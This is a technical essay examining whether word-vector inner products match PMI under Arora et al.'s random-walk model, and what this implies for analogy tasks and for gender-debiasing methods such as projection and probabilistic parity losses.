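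That condition fails for Arora's own vectors. The largest singular value is at least the length of μ times the square root of the number of words, here 0.70 × √68,430 = 183, which is about 17 times the smallest singular value.

Singular values matter to the PMI formula only because they affect Z(c). Expanding the exponentials gives

Z(c) ≈ n + n (c · μ) + ½ × (sum over all words of (c · v(w))²)

where n is the size of the vocabulary. The last sum is largest in the direction of the largest singular value and smallest in the direction of the smallest. To this order, Z(c) is the same in all directions only if μ is zero and all the singular values are equal.

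### Isotropic rows and isotropic vectors

Allen and colleagues argue against isotropy geometrically, without using trained vectors. The row for *doctor* in the PMI table lists log ( p(c | doctor) / p(c) ) for every neighbour c. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so if some neighbours are more probable than usual near *doctor*, others must be less probable. A row therefore can't be all positive or all negative, which leaves two regions of the space of possible rows empty. Allen and colleagues conclude that PMI rows don't have the uniform distribution that Arora's model assumes.

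The argument is correct for rows, but it is very weak evidence against the model. With 50,000 neighbours there are 2^50,000 combinations of signs, and the argument excludes only two of them. More importantly, Arora et al. assume isotropy for vectors with a few hundred dimensions, not for rows with 50,000. If their formula holds, each row is determined by the 300 numbers in v(w), so all the rows lie near a 300-dimensional slice of the larger space and can't be isotropic in it, even if the vectors are perfectly isotropic in their own 300 dimensions. The measurements of μ are much better evidence against the assumption.

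### Length and frequency

The model also predicts that the squared length of a word's vector rises linearly with the log of the word's frequency. Arora and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between the two in their own vectors, so a straight line accounts for 56% of the variation. The fit was closer for frequent words.

The training method makes this correlation between word frequency and vector length more likely, because common words need long vectors to match their high pair counts. But it doesn't guarantee the correlation, because a word's frequency comes from summing its pair counts with every other word, and that sum also depends on the vector's direction unless the other vectors are spread fairly evenly. The correlation is therefore some evidence for the model, but not an independent test of it.

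Arora et al. report that the correlation is "much weaker" for other kinds of vectors, perhaps because those vectors have more free parameters. Allen states that the relation does not appear in practice for SGNS and GloVe.

In GloVe, the bias terms can account for word frequency, so the vectors don't have to. In SGNS, the objective doesn't determine the vectors' lengths. If we double every word vector and halve every context vector, all the products v(w) · u(w′) stay the same. They also stay the same if we stretch the word vectors by a different factor in each direction and shrink the context vectors by the same factors, which can change the relative lengths of the word vectors. So neither method needs the length law for its word–context products to match PMI. But without that law, the argument that derives PMI from the lengths of v(w), v(w′) and their sum doesn't apply to these vectors.

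Frequency also affects the direction of trained vectors, which in the random-walk model is supposed to represent only meaning. Mu and Viswanath found that a word's position along the two directions in which the vectors vary most is visibly related to its frequency.

In an appendix, Allen and colleagues raise a further objection, based on how often a word occurs next to itself. If the word–context product equals PMI, then rearranging the definition of PMI for a word paired with itself gives

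log p(w) = −½ v(w) · u(w) + ½ log p(w, w)

Arora's formula is log p(w) = ‖v(w)‖² / 2d − log Z. The squared length has a plus sign here, while the inner product has a minus sign in the first equation. Allen's group call this difference fundamental and add that Z would have to vary with how often each word co-occurs with itself.

The difference in sign isn't a contradiction by itself, because log p(w, w) also depends on length in Arora's model. Substituting the model's values for log p(w, w), which is 2‖v(w)‖²/d − 2 log Z, and for the inner product turns the first equation into the second. But the objection exposes a doubtful prediction. In the model, the PMI of a word with itself is ‖v(w)‖²/d = 2 log p(w) + 2 log Z, so the more common a word is, the more its co-occurrence with itself should exceed chance. Yet *the* hardly ever stands next to *the*. The prediction can even be impossible for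 common words. A pair of identical words can't be more probable than the word itself, so this PMI can't exceed −log p(w). With Z at 100,000, the formula exceeds that limit for any word more common than about one in 2,150, which includes the pronouns.

### One set of vectors or two

The theorem of Arora et al. is about the inner product of two word vectors, while SGNS and GloVe fit the inner product of a word vector and a context vector. Allen and colleagues show that this difference matters whenever the PMI matrix has negative eigenvalues, as real PMI matrices do.

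Let W be the matrix whose rows are the word vectors, so that WWᵀ is the table of all their inner products. For any list of weights x, one per word, xᵀWWᵀx is the squared length of the weighted sum of the word vectors, which cannot be negative. WWᵀ therefore has no negative eigenvalues and cannot equal a table that has a negative eigenvalue.

The problem is clearest for words that often appear together but don't repeat. Suppose the PMI of *San* and *Francisco* is 5, and each word has a PMI of 0 with itself. If inner products of word vectors equalled PMI, the squared distance between the two vectors would be 0 + 0 − 2 × 5 = −10, which is impossible. Separate context vectors avoid this problem because v(San) can be close to u(Francisco) and far from u(San).

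What a product of two word vectors measures instead depends on how training divides the table between the two sets. Allen's group work it out for a least-squares fit to PMI in which, as in the solution for M*, the two sets differ only in sign along the patterns with negative eigenvalues. Write F for the part of the PMI table that comes from the negative eigenvalues among the patterns the fit keeps, and E for everything it leaves out. Then:

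| Product | What it equals |
|---|---|
| word vector × context vector | PMI − E |
| average vector × average vector | PMI − E − F |
| word vector × word vector | PMI − E − 2F |

The average vector is the mean of a word's two vectors. In the earlier two-word example, where each word has a target of 1 with the other and 0 with itself, the word–context product for the two different words is 1, the product of their averages is 0.5, and the product of their word vectors is 0. Pennington et al. add the two vectors instead of averaging them, which makes the products four times as large, so any comparison of published GloVe vectors with PMI must also account for this.

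The cone in SGNS is an example of the same effect. Subtracting log *k* from every cell adds a strong pattern with a negative sign. This common component correctly contributes −log *k* to a word–context product, but it contributes +log *k* to a product of two word vectors if the word and context vectors share it equally. With five noise words, the two contributions differ by 3.2, which is more than most PMI values. The SGNS fit also doesn't determine word–word products, since doubling the word vectors and halving the context vectors quadruples them without changing the word–context products.

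Nevertheless, a single set can do well on tests. Karkada and colleagues used one vector per word in their simplified objective and came within three points of word2vec on analogies. Allen and colleagues compared one set with two directly, using least-squares fits to PMI on the small text8 corpus:

| Least-squares vectors | Analogies correct | Similarity ratings | Relatedness ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
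| One set | 41.1% | 0.786 | 0.721 |
| Two sets | 42.5% | 0.791 | 0.727 |

Two sets scored slightly higher every time. A single set can use the largest positive eigenvalues and ignore the negative ones. Karkada's table has thousands of positive eigenvalues, more than enough for vectors with 200 dimensions. Evidently the patterns that remain are enough for judging similarity and solving analogies. These tests use only word vectors, though, and don't compare any pair's inner product with its PMI. The inner product for a pair like *San* and *Francisco* could be badly wrong without much effect on the scores.

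Human ratings support the distinction between the two products. In the experiment that produced the two lists of neighbours for *house*, word–context comparisons best matched people's ratings of how *related* two words are, while word–word comparisons best matched ratings of how *similar* they are. PMI measures relatedness, so a test of *doctor* against *he* should use a word vector for one and a context vector for the other.

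### Whether weaker assumptions are enough

Mu and Viswanath tried to preserve the theorem by changing its assumptions to fit what they had found. In their version, each word vector is the sum of a common vector, a component along a small number D of special directions, and a remainder that has no preferred direction. They prove that PMI still approaches v(w) · v(w′)/d as the vocabulary grows, provided that the common vector is bounded and D × A² is small compared with d, where A is the largest coefficient along any special direction.

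The shape of real vectors fits this description quite well. When Mu and Viswanath set aside the 20 strongest directions of word2vec and the 10 strongest of GloVe, the remaining singular values were about as flat as those of a random matrix. They put D × A² at roughly 40 for both sets, which they considered small compared with 300.

However, that check appears to use the vectors at their published lengths. The average word2vec vector has length 2.04, and the inner product of two such vectors divided by 300 is at most 0.014, so the formula would put nearly every PMI close to zero. Realistic PMI values require vector lengths of about √300, or 17.3. Scaling the vectors to that length multiplies D × A² by 72 for word2vec, to about 2,900, and by 4.4 for GloVe, to about 170. Neither is small compared with 300, so the few special directions are too strong for the revised theorem to guarantee the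 formula at a useful scale.

SGNS departs furthest from the original assumptions. Its word vectors share a strong common direction, their lengths don't follow frequency, and its context vectors point in the opposite direction. GloVe also violates the isotropy and length assumptions, but its word and context vectors resemble each other, so treating them as one set is a smaller mistake. Arora et al.'s vectors satisfy the single-set assumption by design and the length law approximately, but their partition function is nearly constant only if c is much shorter than the training objective implies. These tests don't establish, for any of the three methods, the conditions under which the theorem bounds the error. Those conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the inner products could still be close to PMI, which can only be determined by comparing them directly with the counts.

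## How large the error is, and whether it cancels when two words are compared

Arora and colleagues measured the error on their own Wikipedia counts. They trained one set of vectors with the squared-norm objective, which fits the log of the joint probability, and another with the companion objective, which fits PMI directly. They report a weighted average error per term of 5% for the first and 17% for the second.

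### Why PMI has the larger percentage

The theorem leads us to expect a gap of this kind. It allows an error of up to ε in each of log p(w, w′), log p(w) and log p(w′). PMI is the first minus the other two, so its error can reach 3ε. PMI is also much smaller in magnitude than log p(w, w′). For *doctor* and *he*, log p(w, w′) is −10.1 and PMI is 0.693, so an error of 0.2 is 2% of log p(w, w′) but 29% of PMI. This is why Arora et al. warn that the error could be as large as PMI itself.

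For the same reason, the lower percentage doesn't imply a smaller error. A 5% error on a value of −10.1 is about 0.5, while a 17% error on a PMI of 1 is 0.17.

Arora and colleagues give both percentages without a formula, and the choice of formula matters. They can't have averaged the relative error of each pair, because *doctor* and *she* have a PMI of 0 and any error there would be infinite in relative terms. If they divided the total error by the total size of the PMI values, a 17% error means being off by about 0.17 where PMI is around 1. If they divided the total squared error by the total squared PMI, which would suit a least-squares fit, the typical error is √0.17, or 41% of a typical PMI.

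The weighting matters even more. Suppose the average uses the training weights, which are the counts up to a limit of 100, and take nine pairs. One occurs 100 times and its inner product is off by 10%. The other eight occur once each and are off by 100%. The weighted average is

(100 × 10% + 8 × 100%) / 108 = 17%

So the reported figure could hold even if eight out of nine pairs in the table were completely wrong. The average also excludes pairs that never co-occur.

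### Errors centred on zero, and wider for rare pairs

A better picture of single pairs comes from Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*. They trained SGNS on Wikipedia, sampled word pairs uniformly from the same corpus, and computed for each pair

v(w) · u(w′) − ( PMI(w, w′) − log *k* )

The errors were roughly normally distributed and centred near zero, and they varied less for pairs that co-occur more often. Ethayarajh and colleagues call the noise at high frequencies "often negligible", but they plot the distributions and don't report the spread in numbers.

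They also assume that the variance of the error falls to zero as a pair's count grows without limit. That can't be right for a fixed number of dimensions. If we make the corpus ten times as long and nothing else about the language changes, every count and every term in the SGNS objective grows tenfold. The best vectors therefore stay the same, and so does any error due to the rank constraint. A longer corpus does reduce the error in the counts themselves.

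That second error is large for rare pairs. *A Statistical Inference Framework for PMI Estimation and SGNS Word Embeddings* derives the variance of a PMI value calculated from counts:

1/N(w, w′) − 1/N(w) − 1/N(w′) + 2N(w, w′) / ( N(w) N(w′) ) − 1/T

where T is the total number of pairs. The first term dominates. For *doctor* and *he*, with 40 pairs, the standard error is 0.15, and for *doctor* and *she*, with ten, it is 0.31. The log of the ratio between p(doctor | he) and p(doctor | she) then has a standard error of about 0.35, so the 95% range for the ratio of two runs from 1 to 4. The formula treats pairs as independent draws, which real text violates, since a document that mentions a female doctor once will probably do so again.

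Part of the wide spread for rare pairs is therefore noise in the PMI values, which good vectors should not reproduce. The plot can't separate this noise from errors in the vectors.

Errors can also average zero and still be systematic. If every inner product were 0.7 times its PMI, strongly associated pairs would come out too low and pairs that co-occur less often than chance too high, and these errors could cancel in the average. There is weak evidence of such shrinkage in the same paper on PMI estimation, which compared 21 word pairs using 90 SGNS models. The models had 100 dimensions and were trained on the Brown Corpus, about a million words of American English. The inner product rose by only 0.71 for each unit of PMI, and the typical error around the best-fitting line was 1.37. The corpus is tiny and the models solved under 2% of analogies, so these numbers shouldn't be applied to vectors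 trained on billions of words. But a slope of 0.71 would turn the ratio of two for *doctor* into an apparent ratio of 1.63, and averaging over words would not correct it.

### Why analogies are a puzzle

If single inner products are this unreliable, it's odd that word vectors can solve analogies. To complete "*man* is to *woman* as *king* is to …", a program scales all vectors to length 1 and looks for the word d that minimises

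‖ v(man) − v(woman) − v(king) + v(d) ‖²

Expanding the square gives six inner products, one for each pair among the four words. Arora and colleagues point out that the gap between the best and second-best answers is usually smaller than the error in such a sum, so the method could in principle fail completely. Yet on a standard set of about 18,000 questions, accuracy was 71% with their own vectors, 70% with skip-gram, 73% with GloVe and 74% with CBOW.

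Some of the error cancels by subtraction when two candidates are compared. The inner products of *man* with *woman*, *man* with *king* and *woman* with *king* are the same for every candidate, so they don't affect which one is chosen. The three products that involve the candidate remain, and their errors differ from word to word.

Ethayarajh and colleagues offer more practical reasons. The program needs only the nearest word, so an inexact sum can still lead to the right answer, and it excludes the three words in the question. The relations in the tests also mostly concern pairs that co-occur often:

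| Relation | Median count of the pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| City and US state | 4,483 | 74.4% |
| Capital and common country | 3,436.5 | 95.4% |
| Family (*king* and *queen*, etc.) | 1,855 | 83.6% |
| Adjective and comparative | 194.5 | 87.2% |
| Adjective and adverb | 46 | 50.0% |
| Country and currency | 19 | 9.2% |

The two rarest relations do worst. But comparatives do better than cities, even though comparative pairs co-occur 23 times less often than city pairs, so frequency explains only part of the pattern.

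### The noise-reduction theorem

Arora and colleagues have a deeper explanation, in which the small number of dimensions removes noise. Take two words a and b that stand in some relation, such as *man* and *woman*. For every word χ in the vocabulary, write

log ( p(χ | a) / p(χ | b) ) = r(χ) + ζ(χ)

Here r(χ) is the part that all pairs in the relation share, high for words like *Henry* and low for words like *dress*, and ζ(χ) is whatever is peculiar to this pair. By the random-walk theorem, the left side is also v(χ) · ( v(a) − v(b) ) / d plus an error ε(χ). Putting the two together gives

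v(χ) · ( v(a) − v(b) ) = d r(χ) + d ( ζ(χ) − ε(χ) )

Each word gives one such equation, so a vocabulary of 68,430 words gives 68,430 equations for the 300 entries of v(a) − v(b). This is a linear regression, and the last term is its noise.

Now treat the noise as one long list of 68,430 numbers. The regression can absorb only the part of that list that 300 coefficients can imitate. If the noise is random with respect to the word vectors, this part makes up about d/n of its squared length, where n is the number of words. The shared part r, on the other hand, survives if the vectors are able to express it. The theorem (Theorem 4.1) concludes that the noise in v(a) − v(b), relative to the signal, is smaller than the noise in the original list by a factor of about

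√(d/n) = √(300/68,430) = 0.066

or one fifteenth. Noise as large as the signal would shrink to about 7% of it. Fewer dimensions give a smaller factor, which is how Arora and colleagues explain the good results of low-dimensional vectors on analogies.

The theorem has three conditions:

- The smallest singular value of the matrix of word vectors must be at least a constant share of the root mean square of all of them. For Arora's vectors the share is about a third, which can make the result three times worse than 0.066.
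- The noise must have no special alignment with the main directions of the word vectors.
- No word vector may be much longer than √d.

The argument depends mostly on the second condition, which is doubtful. *King* and *queen* differ in more than gender, because many texts about kings are about medieval wars. This is a difference in topic, and the main directions of word vectors represent topics, so the regression would keep this noise along with the signal.

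The first condition can be checked, but it doesn't predict which vectors do well. Of the four methods, CBOW satisfied it least well and had the best analogy score.

To measure how closely the differences within a relation agree, Arora and colleagues computed the main direction of v(a) − v(b) over all pairs in each relation. The individual differences had an average cosine of 0.51 with that direction, so it accounts for about a quarter of a difference vector's squared length, and the rest is specific to the pair. The shared direction is real, since the cosine with the second direction averaged only 0.035, but the differences are far noisier than 7%. Either the original noise was about 25 times as large as the signal or, as seems more likely, much of it did not average out.

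The theorem also treats vectors as the solution of a linear regression, which is only approximately true for SGNS. Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, tested the approximation on text8. To bring SGNS as close as possible to PMI, they used 500 dimensions, one noise word per pair, plain noise frequencies and no subsampling. For each of the 10,000 most common words, they compared the trained vector with the vector given by a linear regression on the word's PMI row. The correlation averaged 0.643 and was 0.825 for *king*. A correlation of 0.643 leaves more than half of the variation in a vector's entries unexplained, though setting all infinite PMI values to 0, as they did, may have lowered the correlation.

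Fournier and Dunbar also argue that the analogy test is a poor measure. A high score partly reflects two other things: *king* and *queen* are similar, and royal words lie in one region while ordinary words for people lie in another. Both can raise the score even when the difference vectors are hardly parallel.

### The error for one chosen word stays

Even if all the conditions held, the theorem would apply to the difference vector as a whole, while a fairness rule needs that vector's inner product with one word. For *doctor* with *he* and *she*, the error in that product, divided by d, is ε(doctor), a single residual of the regression. A regression can have precise coefficients and large residuals. For example, a straight line fitted to thousands of scattered points can have an accurately estimated slope even though many of the points lie far from the line.

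By the same calculation that makes the theorem work, if the fit absorbs d/n, or 0.44%, of the squared noise, the other 99.56% remains in the residuals. A typical residual is therefore still 99.8% as large as the noise it came from. The error for *doctor* hasn't cancelled, though it no longer affects the direction from *she* to *he*.

In the attribute model of Korchinski and colleagues, low-dimensional vectors still solved analogies with excellent accuracy after noise of about 1 was added to every PMI value, enough to make a typical co-occurrence ratio wrong by a factor of 2.7. Vectors can therefore score well on analogies even when their inner products are far from the individual entries of the PMI table used to produce them.

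### What an error of 0.2 does to the ratio

Suppose that each of *doctor*'s two inner products, after removing any constant, is within 0.2 of the PMI it estimates. This is a generous assumption, because the fit to PMI has an error of 17% or more for frequent pairs. In the worst case, the two errors have opposite signs and the difference between the inner products is off by 0.4. A true ratio of two has a logarithm of 0.693, so the measured difference could be anywhere from 0.293 to 1.093, which corresponds to a ratio between 1.34 and 2.98.

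A constraint runs in the other direction. Suppose we adjust the vectors until *doctor* has exactly the same inner product with both pronouns. If the errors are still at most 0.2 each, the true log ratio can be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.4:

| Largest error in each PMI | What the vectors may show for a true ratio of 2 | True ratio when the vectors show exact equality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.81 to 2.21 | 0.90 to 1.11 |
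| 0.1 | 1.64 to 2.44 | 0.82 to 1.22 |
| 0.2 | 1.34 to 2.98 | 0.67 to 1.49 |
| 0.35 | 0.99 to 4.03 | 0.50 to 2.01 |

With errors of 0.2, *doctor* could be 49% more probable near *he* than near *she* although the equation holds perfectly.

These are worst cases. If the two errors are independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.28. The ratio would be off by more than a factor of 1.33 about a third of the time. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, as is plausible for *he* and *she* because they have similar neighbours and therefore similar vectors, the comparison is more accurate than either inner product alone. With a correlation of 0.8 between the errors, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 0.13, or a factor of 1.13.

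The shift by log *k* cancels completely, as does any error that depends only on *doctor*. Errors that depend on how common each pronoun is remain, and the usual smoothing of the noise words alone adds 0.17 to the gap. The 2018 error plot covers single pairs, so it doesn't show whether the errors for two pronouns are correlated. Individual words can come out slightly more or less gendered in the vectors than in the corpus, which *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) attributes to reconstruction error.

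Each error would have to stay below 0.048 to guarantee a ratio within 10% of equality. Even a direct count has a standard error that small only if the pair occurs more than about 430 times.

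## The case for stating fairness constraints through word vectors

Demographic parity is a fairness criterion for decisions. A bank satisfies it for gender if it approves the same share of men's and women's loan applications, so that its decision is statistically independent of gender. To apply this to words, we treat the appearance of *doctor* as the outcome and the pronoun nearby as the protected attribute. Parity then requires

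p(doctor | he) = p(doctor | she)

In the invented corpus, *doctor* forms 50 pairs with the two pronouns, 40 with *he* and 10 with *she*. Under parity, those counts would be 33 and 17. *Doctor* would still occur with *he* about twice as often as with *she*, because the criterion takes the frequency of each pronoun as given. The criterion also doesn't distinguish words that are gendered by definition from words that are gendered by stereotype. *Mother* and *nun* violate parity too, so someone has to choose which words it should cover.

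Anyone who has the corpus can check parity by counting. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, do this with a list of female words such as *she*, *her* and *woman* and a list of male words such as *he*, *him* and *man*. In English Wikipedia, they found *nurse* 3.73 times as probable near the female words as near the male ones. Their method also gives a confidence interval and needs no vectors.

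One reason to state the rule for vectors anyway is that many programs use published vectors without access to the corpus. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) describes a search for computer science students that finds two web pages, identical except that one is John's and the other is Mary's. If the vector for "programming" is closer to the vectors for male names, the search engine may rank John's page higher.

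Word counts can also misrepresent stereotypes. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that *male nurse* is several times more frequent than *female nurse*, since people often leave common assumptions unsaid, yet the vector for *nurse* is closer to *female*. This may be a reason to measure stereotypes with vectors rather than counts. But it also means that a rule about vectors can differ from a rule about the probabilities in the text, and parity concerns those probabilities.

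### From equal probabilities to a right angle

The formula that follows from Arora et al.'s theorem for *doctor* holds for any target word t:

log ( p(t | he) / p(t | she) ) = PMI(t, he) − PMI(t, she) ≈ v(t) · ( v(he) − v(she) ) / d

Under parity the left side is zero, so v(t) must be orthogonal to v(he) − v(she). This turns a requirement about probabilities into a linear equation in the 300 entries of v(t). Ten attribute pairs give ten such equations, which leave at least 290 dimensions free.

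The equation is also easy to enforce. If g is the difference vector, the closest vector to v(t) that satisfies it is

v(t) − ( v(t) · g / ‖g‖² ) g

For example, if v(t) is (3, 4) and g is (1, 1), their inner product is 7 and ‖g‖² is 2. Subtracting 3.5 times g leaves (−0.5, 0.5), which is at right angles to g.

Arora and colleagues use this relation to explain analogies, though they mention that the ratio should be close to 1 for gender-neutral words such as *walks* and *food*. The main papers on fairness constraints don't build on their theorem. Ethayarajh and colleagues, for instance, cite it only for the link between a word's frequency and the length of its vector.

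Two more recent papers assume instead that probability falls with squared distance, in proportion to exp( −‖x − y‖² / 2ρ² ), where ρ sets the scale. *LLM-Assisted Content Conditional Debiasing for Fair Text Embedding* (2024) applies this assumption to vectors for whole texts, and *LightFair* (2025) applies it to the text encoders of image generators. Parity then means equal distances. For word vectors, this is the same as equal inner products only if v(he) and v(she) have the same length.

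### Projection debiasing

Bolukbasi and colleagues had already proposed removing the component along a gender direction, but for geometric reasons. They used word2vec vectors trained on Google News and scaled each to length 1. The occupations closest to *she* were *homemaker*, *nurse* and *receptionist*, and those closest to *he* were *maestro*, *skipper* and *protege*. They wanted neutral words to be equally far from both pronouns, but did not express this as a condition on probabilities.

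A single pair of words is an unreliable guide to gender, since *man* can also be a verb or an exclamation. Bolukbasi's group therefore took ten pairs, including *she* and *he*, *mother* and *father*, and *Mary* and *John*, and computed the main direction of their differences. They subtracted the component along this direction from every word on a list of gender-neutral words, then rescaled the result to length 1. They then adjusted pairs such as *grandmother* and *grandfather* so that the two words differed only along the gender direction. Every neutral word then has the same inner product with both members of a pair. This can erase useful distinctions, such as the use of *grandfather* as a verb for exempting someone from a new regulation, which *grandmother* lacks.

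If inner products measure PMI, the method has a probabilistic meaning, because a word without a gender component is equally probable near *he* and *she*. Scaling the pronoun vectors to length 1 makes this equality inexact. In the random-walk model, with *he* at 2% of the text, *she* at 1% and Z at 100,000, v(he) is about 5% longer than v(she). If PMI(t, she) is 1, equal cosines then imply a PMI(t, he) of 1.05. The error is small in this example and easy to avoid by not rescaling vectors before projection, as Ethayarajh and colleagues advise.

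### Parity as a training objective

In *Probabilistic Bias Mitigation in Word Embeddings*, James and Alvarez-Melis (2019) start from demographic parity. They argue that methods for training word vectors are based on co-occurrence probabilities, so a treatment of bias should use probabilities too. They were also responding to *Lipstick on a Pig*, in which Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found that *nurse* stays close to *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher* after projection, even though *nurse* is no longer closer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones.

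Their first loss function, which training should minimise for each target word, is the sum over attribute pairs (a, b) of

p(t | a) − p(t | b)

As printed, this is a signed difference, so training could keep lowering it by making t less probable near *he* and more probable near *she*. James and Alvarez-Melis describe it as a penalty on the discrepancy, so they presumably intended an absolute value or a square.

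Even then, a difference in probabilities gives more weight to common words. If *doctor* has a probability of 0.002 near *he* and 0.001 near *she*, it contributes 0.001. A word with probabilities of 0.00001 and 0.000001 contributes about a hundredth of that, although it is ten times as probable near *he* as near *she*. A difference of logarithms would measure the ratio instead.

The second loss function addresses indirect bias, the association between stereotyped words. James and Alvarez-Melis select the 500 most male and 500 most female words in the vocabulary according to their position along a gender direction. The male group includes *nfl*, *halfback* and *sgt*, and the female group includes *pageant*, *beauty* and *fertility*. For each target they find the nearest words in each group, sort them by distance and sum

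p(t | mᵢ) − p(t | fᵢ)

where mᵢ and fᵢ are the i-th nearest male and female words. The goal is for t to be as probable near its closest male word as near its closest female word, and likewise for the following pairs. This is harder to justify than parity between pronouns. *Coach* may well be more probable near *nfl* than near *pageant* for reasons that have little to do with gender.

James and Alvarez-Melis applied both losses to 22,000 words from a published set of vectors made with fastText, Facebook's software for word vectors. They stored the vectors as the weights of a single-layer network and adjusted those weights to reduce the loss on each batch of words. The composite method trains on the first loss and then on the second. They stopped training if scores on language tests fell significantly. Their target words were supposed to be gender-neutral, but the list of professions includes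 *actress*, *nun*, *policeman* and *dad*.

For the theory, James and Alvarez-Melis cite Levy and Goldberg and the published version of Hashimoto and colleagues' work, which Alvarez-Melis co-wrote. They don't cite Arora et al. The two theories they cite would give different constraints. In Levy and Goldberg's account, parity means equal inner products of word and context vectors. In Hashimoto and colleagues' random walk, the probability of moving from *he* to t depends on the distance between them, so parity means roughly equal distances from t to the two pronouns. James and Alvarez-Melis use neither constraint. They estimate the probabilities with a formula from SGNS training.

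### The negative-sampling estimate

The formula is

log p(t | he) ≈ log σ( u(t) · v(he) ) + Σ log σ( −u(nᵢ) · v(he) )

where the sum runs over *k* random noise words nᵢ. James and Alvarez-Melis attribute it to Mikolov and colleagues, who used it to replace log p in the training objective. But Mikolov's group wanted good vectors and wrote that approximating the log probability was "not important for our application". Dyer (2014), in *Notes on Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling*, shows that negative sampling is consistent with a language model's probabilities only in a special case, where *k* equals the size of the vocabulary and all words are equally likely as noise.

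With five noise words, the estimate is far too high. Suppose the vectors fit the SGNS targets perfectly and the noise words are unrelated to *he*. For any other unrelated word, the estimated probability is 1/6 × (5/6)⁵ = 0.067, so the estimates for 22,000 such words would sum to about 1,470. For *doctor*, the estimate is 0.115 instead of 0.002.

A poor estimate could still be used for parity if its errors were the same for both pronouns, but the noise terms can make the errors differ, because they contain v(he) in one estimate and v(she) in the other. With the first term alone, equal estimates would imply equal inner products, since σ is strictly increasing. Suppose that the five noise words each have an inner product of −2 with *he* and −1.5 with *she*. The noise terms then sum to −0.63 and −1.01. If u(t) · v(she) is −1.61, the two estimates are equal when u(t) · v(he) is −2.04. The loss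 is then zero, but the inner products differ by 0.43, so under the PMI account t is only 0.65 times as probable near *he* as near *she*.

Training can also lower the loss by moving the vectors of the noise words or the pronouns, without bringing the two inner products of t closer together. Dropping the noise terms and comparing u(t) · v(he) directly with u(t) · v(she) would be simpler and more accurate.

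### The vectors in the fastText files

James and Alvarez-Melis describe their vectors as SGNS vectors, but this appears to be a mistake. The corpus they name (Wikipedia from 2017, the UMBC web corpus and news from statmt.org, totalling 16 billion words) matches the corpus for two files on fastText's *English word vectors* page. Mikolov, Grave and colleagues (2017) trained those vectors with CBOW, as they describe in *Advances in Pre-Training Distributed Word Representations*. An older fastText collection, *Wiki word vectors*, did use skip-gram.

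CBOW scores a word t by the inner product of v(t) with the average of its neighbours' context vectors. In a window of ten neighbours, *he* contributes a tenth of that average. Replacing it with *she* and keeping the other nine words changes the score by v(t) · ( u(she) − u(he) ) / 10. If this change is zero, the model gives t the same score after the swap. Requiring that is a reasonable fairness rule, but it differs from parity between p(t | he) and p(t | she), because the other words around *he* differ from those around *she*. For their best vectors, Mikolov, Grave and colleagues weighted each neighbour's vector by its position, so the effect of a pronoun depends on its position too.

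The files also contain only one vector per word, but the estimate needs a word vector for the pronoun and a context vector for the target. James and Alvarez-Melis's network has a single set of vectors too, so its inner products combine two vectors from the same set. CBOW doesn't fit such products to any statistic.

### Smoothing and bias terms

Even with SGNS, both sets of vectors and a perfect fit, equal inner products don't always mean parity. When *he* is twice as common as *she*, the usual smoothing of the noise words raises v(t) · u(he) by 0.173 relative to v(t) · u(she). If the two products are equal, the log ratio of the probabilities must therefore be −0.173, so

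p(t | he) / p(t | she) = 2^0.75 / 2 = 0.84

Vectors that satisfy the constraint exactly make t 16% *less* probable near *he*.

We can avoid this by swapping the roles. In u(t) · v(he), the target word t is the neighbour, so the noise probability is that of t, which cancels because it is the same for both pronouns. Removing some occurrences of a pronoun before training doesn't matter here either, because the program draws *k* false pairs for each real pair that remains. The formula used by James and Alvarez-Melis assigns the roles this way, but their vectors prevent it from working as intended.

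With GloVe the answer depends on the biases. If v(t) has equal products with u(he) and u(she), then

p(t | he) / p(t | she) = exp( b̃(he) − b̃(she) ) × p(she) / p(he)

The table shows what equal inner products imply when *he* is twice as common as *she*, assuming a perfect fit in every case.

| Vectors | p(t given he) / p(t given she) |
|---|---|
| SGNS, plain noise frequencies | 1 |
| SGNS, smoothed noise, context vectors for the pronouns | 0.84 |
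| SGNS, smoothed noise, word vectors for the pronouns | 1 |
| GloVe, biases equal to log frequency plus a constant | 1 |
| GloVe, biases that rise by 0.9 per unit of log frequency | 0.93 |
| GloVe, equal biases for both pronouns | 0.5 |

Word frequency affects gender comparisons in trained vectors. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) shuffled the words of a corpus at random, which removes any real association between them. Measures based on cosines of SGNS or GloVe vectors still varied with word frequency, but the difference in PMI, calculated from counts, did not. Because the vector measures used cosines, the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect is due to smoothing or biases.

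### The debiasing theorem

Ethayarajh and colleagues justify projection more strongly, claiming that under certain conditions it is equivalent to training on an unbiased corpus. Let M be the table that training factorises, which for SGNS is shifted PMI, and let S be a set of attribute pairs. They call a word w unbiased if M(w, x) = M(w, y) for every pair (x, y) in S. This condition is demographic parity for a PMI table, but for a table of log counts, which they assume GloVe factorises, it requires equal counts with both pronouns, as in the last row of the table above, where t is half as probable near *he*.

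Let B be the space spanned by all the differences v(x) − v(y). For every word w outside the attribute pairs, let v₀(w) be v(w) minus its projection onto B. The theorem is that if there is no reconstruction error, the table of products v₀(w) · u(w′) is unbiased with respect to S.

The proof is short. By construction, v₀(w) is at right angles to every difference in B, so

v₀(w) · ( v(x) − v(y) ) = 0

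Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that, without reconstruction error, every context vector is the same multiple λ of its word vector. It follows that

v₀(w) · ( u(x) − u(y) ) = λ v₀(w) · ( v(x) − v(y) ) = 0

and the entries for x and y in the new table are equal.

The guarantee covers only the pairs in S, so removing the difference between *man* and *woman* does not necessarily make a word neutral between *policeman* and *policewoman*. The guarantee also requires removing the whole space B, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues remove only its main direction.

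A more serious problem is that the two premises contradict each other for real text. If u(w) = λ v(w) for every word, the nonzero eigenvalues of the table of word–context products all have the same sign, but real PMI tables have both positive and negative eigenvalues.

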